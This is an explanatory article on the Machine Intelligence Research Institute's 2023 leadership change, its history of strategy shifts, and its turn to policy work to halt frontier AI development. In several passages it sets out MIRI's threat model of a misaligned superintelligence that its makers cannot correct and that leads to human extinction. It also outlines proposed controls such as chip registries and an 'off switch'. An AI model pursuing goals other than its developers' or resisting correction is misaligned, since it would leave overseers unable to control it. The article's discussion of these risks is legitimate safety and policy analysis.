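# MIRI's 2023 change of leadership: Malo Bourgon becomes chief executive

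## What was MIRI, and who ran it before 2023?

In October 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that Malo Bourgon had become its chief executive. Nate Soares, the previous chief executive, became president, and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky became chair of the board. The change matters outside MIRI because MIRI's research helped establish the field of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend), according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Malo Bourgon* profile, and because MIRI (2023) said in the same announcement that technical research was no longer its top priority.

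MIRI focuses on smarter-than-human AI, or superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people across the board. It worries that such a system could have the wrong goals, because developers of modern AI do not write out a system's goals. They train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the finished system will pursue what its developers had in mind. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, compared this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced brains that pursue other goals, to the point of inventing birth control. A weak system with the wrong goals is a nuisance, but people may not be able to correct one that out-thinks them, and MIRI (2024) expects that rushing ahead would very likely end in human extinction.

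### Changes of strategy, 2000–2016

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to bring smarter-than-human AI about as fast as possible. The founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption after examining it properly, and by MIRI's own account the institute turned to alignment around 2003. That date is imprecise, because the institute had some concern for safety almost from the beginning, alongside its intention to build such an AI. An independent chronology, Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gives the mission on MIRI's tax filings for 2000–2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and Yudkowsky published a long document called *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.

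From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI worked mainly on building communities. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason well, and in 2009 started LessWrong, a discussion site from which the institute recruited. A rationality-training group inside MIRI later became a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

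Then MIRI dropped most of this. Singularity University acquired the conference in December 2012, and in 2013 MIRI took its present name and announced that it would focus solely on research, with much less effort on public outreach. MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for cutting outreach: it was unclear that more of it would achieve much, and research centres at Oxford and Cambridge were stepping up their own outreach, with a prestige that MIRI could not match. The case for mathematics was partly that it could interest the many academics who reject the assumptions behind arguments about the long-run future of AI, since a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring why MIRI wants it solved. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) reaffirmed the focus on research and promised further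 cuts to outreach.

The 2013 turn also produced a compromise on MIRI's purpose. Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI itself, or something equivalent to it, creating a safe superintelligence. Luke Muehlhauser, then the chief executive, was less sure that MIRI should try. According to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), they agreed on new wording for the bylaws, under which MIRI exists to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". As Timelines records it, the mission still allowed MIRI to build such a system "as necessary".

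The research programme that followed was called Agent Foundations, after an agenda that MIRI published in 2014. It studied how an ideal reasoning agent would think and decide, given that a real agent is smaller than the world it reasons about, is part of that world, and has to reason about itself. Soares gave an example of what was missing in a 2015 question-and-answer session. Even with unlimited computing power, he said, he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued the simple goal of producing as much diamond as possible. One of the programme's better-known results, logical induction (2016), is a theory of how a reasoner can sensibly assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. The programme aimed for what Soares called "deconfusion", getting to the point where people could think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense,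 so that later developers would understand the problem clearly. Nobody at MIRI thought that an engineer could use logical induction directly in a product.

MIRI was small. In June 2015 its research team had three people, with a fourth due in August. Two of Soares's answers in that 2015 session are notable given what MIRI did later. When a reader asked for the most neglected task in reducing existential risk, he named policy work and international coordination. He also said he could see only two sorts of path to a good outcome: building an aligned AI first, or a very large amount of global coordination. Both looked hard to him, but the technical path looked "slightly more promising", and MIRI put its effort there.

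### The 2017 research push and the verdict of December 2020

In 2017 MIRI added a second line of research, which became its largest focus over the next three years. The ideas came from Yudkowsky, Soares and the MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein. Besides the rare kind of mathematician that Agent Foundations had needed, the new work needed programmers to build software that tested the theorists' intuitions, and to revise it quickly. As Soares described it, the most ambitious strand sought an alternative to gradient descent, another low-level method of producing capable systems that would be about as widely applicable but that people could inspect and aim from the start. A second strand looked for parts of cognition that could be made transparent, and a third ran experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a computational setting. Soares conceded that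 most outsiders would see no practical interest in any of this work, and that the new algorithms would not soon handle tasks such as sorting cat pictures.

He gave few further details, because MIRI had also decided to keep most of its results private unless it saw a specific reason to release them. One reason was that an insight into how to aim an AI might also help someone build a more powerful one, and nobody can tell in advance which insights will do so. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. MIRI explicitly ruled out outreach. Soares wrote that its only aim was progress on the core problems, and that plenty of other groups were already working on persuasion.

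Soares listed the policy's drawbacks as harder recruiting, less feedback from outside, and donors who could not judge what they were paying for. The last of these may well have come true. According to Timelines, MIRI's year-end fundraiser brought in about $2.5 million in 2017, $951,817 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019. In its own review of the decline, MIRI named the secrecy as one of several possible causes, along with lower cryptocurrency prices and a change in US tax law. But large grants more than filled the gap. The biggest, $7.7 million over two years, came in early 2020 from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk.

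MIRI announced the end of the project in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 21, 2020). Bourgon wrote the post and quoted Soares's central judgment that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the focus of their main efforts.

That statement describes only a loss of confidence by the two people whose ideas had largely started the project, not a theorem that turned out false or an experiment that gave the wrong answer. MIRI had published almost none of the work, so nobody outside could check the verdict. Soares did not know whether the fault lay with MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the field or the underlying theory. Slow progress was part of the problem. He thought alignment research had to succeed before AI with general abilities at or above the human level arrived, so a project that moved too slowly was worth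 abandoning even if it might eventually succeed. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and a few staff stayed on to try to rescue it. Others moved to different experiments or left.

The failed push was separate from MIRI's Agent Foundations work. In the same update, MIRI named two theoretical projects as its most interesting public work of the year: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without first fixing the boundary between agent and world, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. Opinion inside MIRI on the failed push has remained fairly kind. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser five years later (MIRI, 2025), an employee, speaking personally, said that what is presumably the same project (the comment dates it to 2020 and 2021) was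 "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing.

The update listed three possible replacements. MIRI might host a range of approaches to alignment, commit to one entirely new approach, or carry the 2017 ideas forward in another form. All three were research plans. At the end of 2020, MIRI's published options did not include public advocacy or policy, and its leaders were just as pessimistic about alignment work elsewhere.

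The search took up the next two years without producing a research plan that Soares and Yudkowsky believed in. MIRI says that in 2021–2022 it also gave small-scale support to both existing research programmes, held discussions with other people working on AI risk, and wrote up its background views. The discussions included long conversations, published from November 2021, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argued with researchers such as Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. The best-known write-up is probably Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022), which lists reasons to expect catastrophe. MIRI also offered $200,000 for a dataset of stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, and another $1 million for scaling it up, on the theory that a language model trained on it would be easier to understand.

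In 2021 MIRI had money but lacked a plan. That May, according to Timelines, it announced cryptocurrency gifts of about $15.6 million from an anonymous donor, who capped spending at $2.5 million a year until 2024, and about $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of Ethereum. MIRI had spent a little over $7.4 million in all of 2020. It had thought seriously about leaving the Bay Area, but in July 2021 it decided to stay for the time being, citing uncertainty about its long-term strategy. Late that year Yudkowsky wrote that he did not "see a way out through hard work alone".

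### The people and their posts

Yudkowsky has been at MIRI from the start, and before 2023 he was a senior research fellow and board member. In 2013 MIRI credited him with doing more than anyone to develop the technical side of its subject. He is not on Timelines' list of the organisation's leaders from 2004 on, which runs from Tyler Emerson through Michael Vassar and Muehlhauser to Soares, but he still had influence. Settling the bylaws in 2013 required his agreement, and his loss of hope was half of the verdict in 2020.

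Muehlhauser left in 2015 for a research job at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He named Soares as his successor in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2015), and Soares took over on June 1. Soares had been a software engineer at Google, attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013 and joined the staff soon afterwards. In *Taking the reins at MIRI* (So8res, 2015), posted under his username, he counted a dozen papers in his first year or so, half of them as primary author, and listed growing the research team as one of his top priorities.

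Bourgon joined MIRI in 2012, shortly after finishing a master's degree in engineering at the University of Guelph in Ontario. He worked on operations, including the first research workshops, the immigration process that let MIRI hire from abroad, and the fundraising systems. MIRI (2016) announced his promotion to chief operating officer on March 30, 2016, which made him second-in-command. He supervised the operations team, planned events, managed the finances and oversaw internal systems, and he helped Soares with strategy and outreach. MIRI said he had recently begun to represent it in meetings with philanthropists, government agencies and AI companies. Soares welcomed the appointment partly because it would free his own time for strategy, recruiting, fundraising and research.

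These titles carry different powers. In a US nonprofit, the board of directors has final authority. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, approves the budget, and must keep the organisation to its stated purpose. The board acts by vote, so a director acting alone cannot give orders to staff. The chair leads the board's meetings and usually shapes the agenda, but ordinarily has one vote like the other directors. The chief executive runs the organisation from day to day, hiring people and spending money within limits the board sets, and may also be a director.

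MIRI followed this pattern. Its board asked Muehlhauser to take the top job in 2011 and unanimously backed Soares four years later, according to *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015). Before 2023 the chair was Edwin Evans, who had joined the investor Jaan Tallinn in matching donations to MIRI up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–2011. MIRI explained in 2023 that it uses the word "director" in a job title only if the holder sits on the board, so "Executive Director" meant that Soares was both chief executive and a board member.

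The law also limits what any of these people can do with MIRI's money. MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts it from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. In exchange, it may not support or oppose candidates for office, and it may do only a limited amount of lobbying, meaning attempts to influence legislation. Educating the public about a danger does not by itself count as lobbying. The lobbying limit hardly mattered when MIRI spent its budget on mathematics and Haskell code, but it constrains an institute that wants new laws. Salaried employees' time counts toward the limit, as a staff member told readers in the discussion under MIRI's announcement.

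## What did the October 2023 announcement change, and why?

Bourgon began doing the chief executive's job on trial in February 2023, and MIRI made the change official in June but did not announce it publicly until October. On October 7, before the announcement appeared, a researcher who had worked with Soares told LessWrong readers that Soares had already stepped down and that MIRI's website was out of date. The researcher later edited the comment to link to the announcement. The 2015 handover, by contrast, was public before it took effect. Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, congratulated Soares on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, about three weeks before he took over.

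Gretta Duleba, MIRI's new communications manager, wrote the 2023 post with help from Bourgon and from Rob Bensinger, a member of her team. MIRI conceded in the post that the news was "somewhat overdue". Duleba left most of the new strategy for later posts to avoid delaying the news further, and MIRI published its strategy update in January 2024. Until then, readers had only a short statement of what the new leaders meant to do. When one reader complained that the post looked very corporate, Bourgon replied that updates about team changes can be a little dry.

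The changes affected eight people:

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon | Chief operating officer | Chief executive officer, without a board seat |
| Nate Soares | Executive Director and board member | President and board member |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Senior research fellow and board member | Senior research fellow and chair of the board |
| Edwin Evans | Chair of the board | Board member |
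| Alex Vermeer | Already running the operations team | Chief operating officer |
| Jimmy Rintjema | Business operations, including finance and personnel | Chief financial officer |
| Lisa Thiergart | New senior hire | Research manager |
| Gretta Duleba | New senior hire | Communications manager |

Vermeer and Rintjema mostly received titles for work they were already doing, although Rintjema also gained some authority. Vermeer had worked closely with Bourgon for more than ten years, and Rintjema had been with MIRI since 2015.

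Thiergart was to manage research and Duleba communications, which MIRI called its two main focus areas. Thiergart had spent several years in machine-learning labs and start-ups, and eight months on alignment research at SERI MATS, a training programme for people entering the field. Duleba had managed large engineering teams at Google and then worked as an independent relationship counsellor. Bourgon wrote in the comments that he had approached her about the communications work.

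### Board seats and research budgets

Bourgon took over from Soares in running MIRI but did not get a seat on the board, which is why his title is "CEO" and not "Executive Director". Soares, who had a board vote while he ran MIRI, kept his seat.

MIRI did not say who would prevail in a dispute, so the answer has to be inferred from how US nonprofits ordinarily work. If the board considered overruling or dismissing its chief executive, Soares and Yudkowsky would each have a vote and Bourgon would have none. Duleba named three directors (Yudkowsky, Soares and Evans). If they made up the whole board, Soares and Yudkowsky together had a majority, though neither could have overruled Bourgon alone. Bourgon answered to a board that included his predecessor and the organisation's founder, which is a weaker formal position than Soares had held.

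Bourgon shared influence over MIRI's strategy with Soares and Yudkowsky. Duleba wrote that Bourgon was taking on "greater responsibility for steering the organization", that Soares would keep a central role in setting its vision and strategy, and that Yudkowsky became chair because his views already carried a lot of weight in its direction. She did not rank the three. Given her explanation, the new post probably added little to Yudkowsky's power. Soares's position is less clear, because "president" has no fixed meaning in US nonprofits and is sometimes another name for the chief executive. At MIRI it evidently meant a senior role in strategy without responsibility for running the organisation.

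Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical work was most promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget to fund the research he preferred. These budgets were in addition to the research that MIRI funded as an organisation. MIRI did not publish the amounts and described the arrangement only as current practice.

In most organisations the chief executive would settle such a disagreement or ask the board to approve one proposal. MIRI's board instead let each of the three men pursue his own approach. That makes some sense for an institute whose main research push had failed and whose leaders had not agreed on a replacement. If nobody knows which line of work will succeed, choosing only one may mean dropping the one that would have worked. The drawbacks are that each project gets less money and fewer people, and that none of the three has to persuade the other two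 before spending.

The budgets also suggest that the board considered Bourgon's technical judgement worth funding alongside that of Soares and Yudkowsky, though this too is an inference. Bourgon had spent his career at MIRI in operations, and the board could have divided the money between the two researchers. But he controlled only one of the three budgets, so Soares and Yudkowsky could presumably fund work that he thought unpromising.

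### Old practice and new authority

MIRI's first explanation was that the new titles matched how it already worked. For years, Soares had concentrated on high-level strategy and research while Bourgon handled much of the day-to-day running. In a statement in Duleba's post, Soares called the change "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo". As an example of Bourgon's work, he said that Bourgon had acquired a rural residence during the Covid pandemic for all staff who wanted to avoid cities, and had got it running smoothly.

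The older evidence largely supports this. MIRI put Bourgon in charge of operations in 2016, partly to free Soares for strategy and research. By 2023 they had divided the work roughly this way for seven years, and Bourgon said his share had kept growing.

The change partly recognised existing practice, because Bourgon already ran MIRI from day to day. But MIRI said that he was also taking on "a lot more decision-making authority", which must have meant more of a say in the organisation's direction. In 2016 his part in strategy had been to assist Soares, and although Bourgon wrote the 2020 post on the end of the research push, its central judgment was Soares's.

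How much authority moved is harder to show from outside. Bourgon recruited Duleba for communications, which had just become MIRI's top priority, and he signed the January 2024 strategy update as chief executive. Both are consistent with a real transfer of authority but don't prove one, because a chief operating officer can also recruit people and Bourgon had written for MIRI on strategy before. MIRI called the change "partly" an attempt to reflect long-standing practice, so it did not claim that the new titles were only a formality.

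MIRI did not list a shortage of money among its reasons, and this was probably not a hidden reason either. A staff member told a donor in the comments that MIRI had about $20 million, mainly because of cryptocurrency gifts in 2021.

### Political openings

Soares gave a further reason in his statement. He had seen few hopeful paths in recent years, but wider awareness of AI had opened "new social and political possibilities" over the previous year or so. He thought Bourgon was better placed than he was to take advantage of many of them.

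Soares did not say why Bourgon was better placed. Experience is one likely reason, since Bourgon was already meeting government agencies on MIRI's behalf by 2016. Another is that the job had changed. It now required more coordination with politicians, journalists and allied organisations, whereas running a small group of mathematicians who keep their results private had depended above all on research judgment. Bourgon had done coordination work inside MIRI for a decade.

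The openings were real. Bourgon addressed the US Senate's AI Insight Forum on November 29, 2023, less than two months after the announcement (Bourgon 2023, *Written statement*). Senate leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators had invited him to a session on risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". This shows that the Senate wanted to hear from MIRI's chief executive, but not that Soares would have done worse in his place, which nobody can test.

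The political openings may explain why MIRI made the change permanent in June 2023 better than they explain why it started Bourgon's trial that February. According to a staff member in the comments, MIRI had joined the public calls to stop building toward human-level AI by late December 2022, but mostly on general principle and for lack of better ideas. The staff member recalled that MIRI's greater optimism about policy came mostly later, in 2023. Soares's phrase "the past year or so" is loose enough to fit either reading.

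Bourgon was also not the main person speaking to the public for MIRI. Duleba's examples of public communication in the post included a TED talk and a *TIME* article that called for shutting AI development down, both by Yudkowsky. If Soares was right about Bourgon's advantage, it probably lay more in private meetings and in building an organisation that could follow up on such appearances than in making the case publicly.

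### Low morale

Soares mentioned in the same statement that morale had been low. A reader posting as Thoth Hermes thought this conflicted with Soares's remark about the status quo, and asked why low morale was a sign that the status quo should remain in place.

In explaining the change, Bourgon wrote that staff were on average quite pessimistic about humanity's chances, and that to most of them the situation had felt worse with each of the past few years. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research directions they had believed in most and had found no others they were very hopeful about. Both men showed their despair openly, and Bourgon thought it had been rough for an organisation like MIRI to have its chief executive and its founder do so at the same time.

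Bourgon then explained what Soares had meant by the status quo. Over about seven years as chief operating officer, Bourgon had taken on more and more of the work that most organisations give to their most senior leader. But Soares was "definitely still the one in charge", so he had a large effect on MIRI's internal culture. Bourgon considered himself stronger than Soares at some parts of managing and leading people, and hoped that as chief executive he could "rally the troops" better than Soares had.

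This removes the contradiction, because the administration could stay as it was while the person who set the tone changed. It also means that low morale was closer to a reason for the change than Soares suggested in his statement, since Bourgon named managing people as something he could do better.

Bourgon's diagnosis implies that the change could only partly lift the gloom, though. He traced it partly to Yudkowsky and Soares, and only one of them gave up a post. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, and Soares kept a central role in strategy. The underlying cause was a belief that humanity would probably not survive, which did not depend on who ran MIRI. Bourgon shared enough of that belief to write of "these dire times" in the same comment. He hoped that better management would help people who expected the worst. MIRI published no measure of morale before or after the change, so outsiders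 could not tell whether it did.

Other readers argued about whether the leaders should show despair at all. One critic wrote that good morale is better for organisations, and that people can believe accurately that a situation is bad without displaying hopelessness. The critic also thought that open despair had helped to create an opposing camp of optimists. Another reader thought the reverse had happened, and that some pessimists had become extremely blunt because many optimists kept passing over the arguments for pessimism. The two positions are compatible, since bluntness may have helped get outsiders to take the danger seriously and still have been hard on the people who worked with it every day.

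### Criticism of Soares's management

While MIRI was preparing to announce the change, Soares, its outgoing chief executive, was facing public criticism as a manager. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses Kwa's year on a small MIRI research team, from September 2022 to September 2023. The team set out to understand how an AI's abilities might extend further than its alignment, then moved on to the basic workings of goal-directed thought. Soares mentored the team loosely, meeting with it about one week in six, for roughly four hours a day.

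Kwa was disappointed with the results, which he blamed on the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual research methods and difficulty in communicating with him. Kwa said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone was on the wrong track, and that the team learned to voice less disagreement. Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because the ideas might help others build more capable AI. But Kwa felt little resentment. He did not think the team could have expected to do better without Soares, because betting on his way of thinking had been the point of the project.

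His teammates were divided, as they told Bird Concept and colleagues. Jeremy Gillen said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, though he guessed that communication problems had made the project about twice as slow. Peter Barnett found the conversations uncomfortable and thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising, but said he too had gained a great deal. Vivek Hebbar was still pursuing a line of research that he said would not have existed without Soares's mentorship. Soares replied that he had been happy to fund the team but reluctant to give it much personal attention, and had agreed to a "sad/grudging" compromise.

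Commenters under the conversation discussed Soares's conduct more generally. A former operations contractor described angry outbursts over small matters in 2017 and 2018, and wanted MIRI to warn new staff. A researcher from outside MIRI described a 2022 conversation with Soares as aggressive and hurtful, but noted that a fair number of MIRI's current and former employees said their dealings with him were basically fine. Soares apologised to the contractor and said the account sounded accurate but left out some context. He said he had worked on the problem with some success and cut the number of people who reported to him. He denied breaking shared norms, because he thought people follow different ones, but accepted that his seniority gave him more of the responsibility for making conversations go well.

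One commenter suggested that Soares should move to a different role and that MIRI should find someone else to run it. Soares had already left the post, and the suggestion prompted the reply on October 7. The public criticism began in October, about four months after the change became official and eight months after the trial started, so it cannot have caused the handover. Some of the complaints were much older, however, and could have played a part in private. Duleba's announcement does not mention them, and Bourgon's remark about his own strengths as a manager is too general to show whether they did.

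Thiergart, posting as lisathiergart, replied for MIRI later in the discussion. She thanked the people who had spoken up and said she had joined earlier that year partly because "we believe we can do better on this", which suggests people at MIRI knew about the problem before the public discussion. At the time of her comment, Soares did not directly manage any staff. Thiergart would manage new research staff by default, and they would not need to deal with Soares. If he ever wanted to manage researchers again, candidates would first see reports of other people's experiences, talk to staff who had worked with him and read his guide to communicating with him. Those who agreed would start with a trial period, and MIRI would support them if problems arose, for example with a new manager or a severance agreement.

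She also promised a communications policy that would bind all staff, including Soares. She expected it to be vague, but thought a written clause would make it easier for people to raise a problem. She thought his exceptional skills did not excuse his behaviour, though she believed he cared deeply about his colleagues, and MIRI still wanted his contributions.

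## How did the change of leadership prepare the turn to policy?

In February 2023, the month Bourgon began his trial as chief executive, Yudkowsky went on the podcast *Bankless* to explain why he expected AI to kill everyone. In March he published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, and he later gave a short TED talk. The article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing, although MIRI had expected most people to dismiss such arguments. Harlan Stewart, a new member of the communications team, recalled this response when he revived MIRI's newsletter in early 2024.

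OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also impressed some MIRI staff more than they had expected, MIRI wrote in its strategy update of January 2024. Those staff now found it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. That autumn, MIRI asked most of its researchers when AI with roughly human-level general abilities would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6; one researcher answered 52.

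The same models made politics look more hopeful. A staff member wrote under MIRI's October announcement that ordinary people could now try GPT-4, so human-level AI no longer sounded like science fiction to them. MIRI had based its expectations of the public too much on people in the technology industry, who tended to dismiss the arguments. It had also long preferred to say little about how powerful AI could become, because it feared that people would get excited and build it faster. By October 2023, many at MIRI thought AI had already attracted so much attention that silence no longer helped.

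Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, also warned publicly of the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

All this is good evidence that people had begun to take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that they would support a halt. Page views measure attention, and the executives who signed the statement kept building more powerful systems. MIRI staff also cited polling, and the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies how to communicate the danger, told MIRI that its measurements of the *TIME* article's effectiveness were "actually pretty good".

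Bourgon did not create this opening, and his influence is easier to see in what MIRI did next.

### From communication to policy

In an October 2023 post, MIRI described its new focus as "broad public communication" and barely mentioned policy. One reader commented to ask whether MIRI should have a policy division. The reader argued that Congress was unusually keen to learn about AI, but that until recently almost nobody had been telling it MIRI's view that alignment is hard, that testing models for dangerous capabilities is not enough, and that the world needs a moratorium. The reader suggested that MIRI could start its own team or take a larger role in the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that was trying to fill the gap.

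Duleba thought a division unlikely. She cited the limits on a 501(c)(3) charity's policy spending and said MIRI gave technical advice to the Center for AI Policy and other allies, which she considered a fairly good use of its resources. The reader replied that many charities get around these limits by setting up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which allows far more lobbying.

Tax law was probably only one of the obstacles, because a colleague gave a different reason in the same discussion under MIRI's post. This was probably Bourgon, since Duleba had named only him and Yudkowsky as spending time on policy. The colleague said he and a couple of others had been planning with policy organisations and talking to people they already knew in government. He was interested in exploring direct discussions with policymakers, but found it "much less clear" that they should become an important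 focus, because such work was far outside MIRI's expertise.

Three months later, in the January update, Bourgon reversed the order. MIRI now put policy first, aiming to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Communication came second, as "instrumental support for our policy objective", and research third.

The reversal was smaller than it looks. In October MIRI staff already hoped that public demand would lead to laws limiting the training of advanced AI and the sale of the chips it needs, so communication was a means to policy even then. In January, Bourgon wrote that MIRI's tax status limited the policy programmes it could carry out, and that it worked closely with organisations freer to engage in advocacy. Much of MIRI's own work toward policy would still be communication. Stewart, writing soon afterwards, named "broad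 public communication and policy change" together as the top priority. The main differences were that MIRI now stated its political goal outright, and that its chief executive had put proposals to the Senate in the meantime.

### What Bourgon asked the Senate for

Bourgon's written statement for the AI Insight Forum is dated November 29, 2023, and he took part in the forum on December 6 as one of sixteen attendees. Schumer opened by asking them for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI could lead to a doomsday scenario, while senators and their staff took notes. At the start of the year, MIRI would not have predicted that much interest.

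Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, told the senators that current AI did not threaten human existence, but that systems in the near future might well do so as they learned to carry out complex tasks without people involved. He thought alignment could plausibly take several generations of research, and that human extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built smarter-than-human AI before solving it. He therefore wanted global checks to prevent anyone from building such a system until there was broad scientific consensus that it was safe.

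Within the United States, Bourgon proposed a new federal office to monitor AI risks and license the most advanced development. In the meantime, the government could require companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had just announced. If the results revealed a national security emergency, the institute could have the power to stop development. He also pointed out that the recent executive order on AI required developers to report the results of any tests they ran but did not clearly require them to run any, so a company could avoid reporting bad results by not testing. He did not trust voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to fill this gap, because the financial incentive to keep building was too strong.

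He wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI or let anyone else build it on their territory. Export controls would keep countries outside the coalition from getting advanced chips or the means to make them.

Chips were central to the plan because computing power was the main ingredient of advanced AI that was hard to obtain. A government that knows where the chips are can identify who could train a dangerous system, and can intervene. Bourgon asked Congress to create a registry of advanced AI chips that recorded their location, owner, use and cluster size, and to give the Commerce Department more money to stop smuggling. He also asked it to fund research into how inspectors could verify whether a computing cluster was being used for AI. His most ambitious proposal was an international alliance to confine all of the most advanced AI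 hardware to a limited number of monitored clusters. The terms would be the same for every signatory, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

Most of these measures would have given governments the information and legal powers to stop AI development later, but few would have stopped anything immediately. A senator who doubted that AI threatened human survival could still have supported better export enforcement or a study of chip security, so the list was easier to act on than Yudkowsky's demand in *TIME* for an indefinite moratorium. Stewart called the statement the best current write-up of MIRI's policy recommendations. MIRI's most detailed proposals came from its new chief executive, which is probably the clearest sign that the change of leadership shaped the turn to policy.

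### The January 2024 argument

The strategy update started from MIRI's existing expectation that humanity would go extinct and its view that smarter-than-human AI might be only a few years away. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make enough progress in time. Those researchers, including MIRI's own, had made little progress so far, and MIRI thought most of the field either worked on side issues or assumed away the central difficulties.

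If research needed more time, governments would have to provide it. Until recently MIRI had thought an enforceable worldwide moratorium so difficult that it had much more hope in a technical solution. In 2023 it became even less hopeful about research, and the public response to its outreach made it more hopeful about politics, which now seemed the more promising of the two. Bourgon still wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

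The argument therefore compares two poor chances, and it can hold even if governments seem unlikely ever to agree to a halt. It depends much more on MIRI's pessimism about alignment. A MIRI staff member conceded this in the comments, writing that he would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

If governments would not agree to a halt now, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. Much of what Bourgon had asked the Senate for fits this description. MIRI also argued that early policy work could help after a major AI disaster short of extinction, because alarmed policymakers would then have precedents and earlier work to build on.

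MIRI did not want the halt to last forever, and said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. But Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment. They preferred to make humans smarter first, for example by uploading (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), and to leave alignment to those smarter people. Others at MIRI were more or less hopeful about this. Soares thought this approach would also help regulators, who would struggle to tell when AI had become safe but could more easily judge whether human enhancement had worked.

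That route would probably require a very long halt. One commenter on the update saw no feasible way for uploading or gene editing to work within the next few decades. Another replied that scientists already knew enough genetic variants to raise the IQ of embryos by about 30 points. Even if that is true, the children would need some twenty years to grow up before they could do research.

### "Shut it Down"

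In May 2024 Duleba turned the January priorities into a plan for public communication, which kept essentially the same policy but stated it more bluntly. Under the heading "Shut it Down", MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince the major powers to end the development of frontier AI systems (the most advanced ones) worldwide before it was too late.

Duleba argued for bluntness because of how legislatures work. Politicians build coalitions by trading concessions, and she feared this would reduce any law meant to keep humanity alive to an ineffective compromise. She believed they would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". While working to convince them, MIRI would also ask governments and AI companies to install the off switch, which she defined as international controls on computing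 power sufficient to halt dangerous development, with streamlined procedures for using them.

MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. It also hoped to reach some of their advisers, particularly those with national security experience, and the general public, whose demands elected politicians want to satisfy. It still wanted to reach highly technical readers because they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

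Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to stay within the Overton window, the range of views people can voice in public debate without being dismissed. She replied that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window. Many other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, she wrote, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that a moderate message would never motivate the drastic measures MIRI wanted. She accepted that, in the short term, people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it to meetings.

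MIRI had already learned that speaking plainly can backfire. Yudkowsky had written in *TIME* that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In October 2023, Duleba, who had helped edit the draft before joining MIRI, called the wording a mistake. MIRI had not anticipated how people would receive the sentence, and if it had, it would probably have made the meaning clearer.

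This approach is in some tension with Soares's hope that Bourgon would be good at taking advantage of political openings, since he would need to be invited to meetings to do so. Bourgon's Senate statement suggests one way to combine the two. He told the senators plainly that he expected extinction, then listed first steps they could take without sharing his view.

Duleba did not want MIRI to depend more heavily on its founder, Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already in short supply. MIRI therefore looked for another spokesperson and made no special effort to increase Yudkowsky's fame. Duleba gave priority to material that would stay useful for years: a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference. MIRI left protests to other groups. It also decided against demonstrating frightening AI capabilities, partly because it believed it would be too late by the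 time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying ones.

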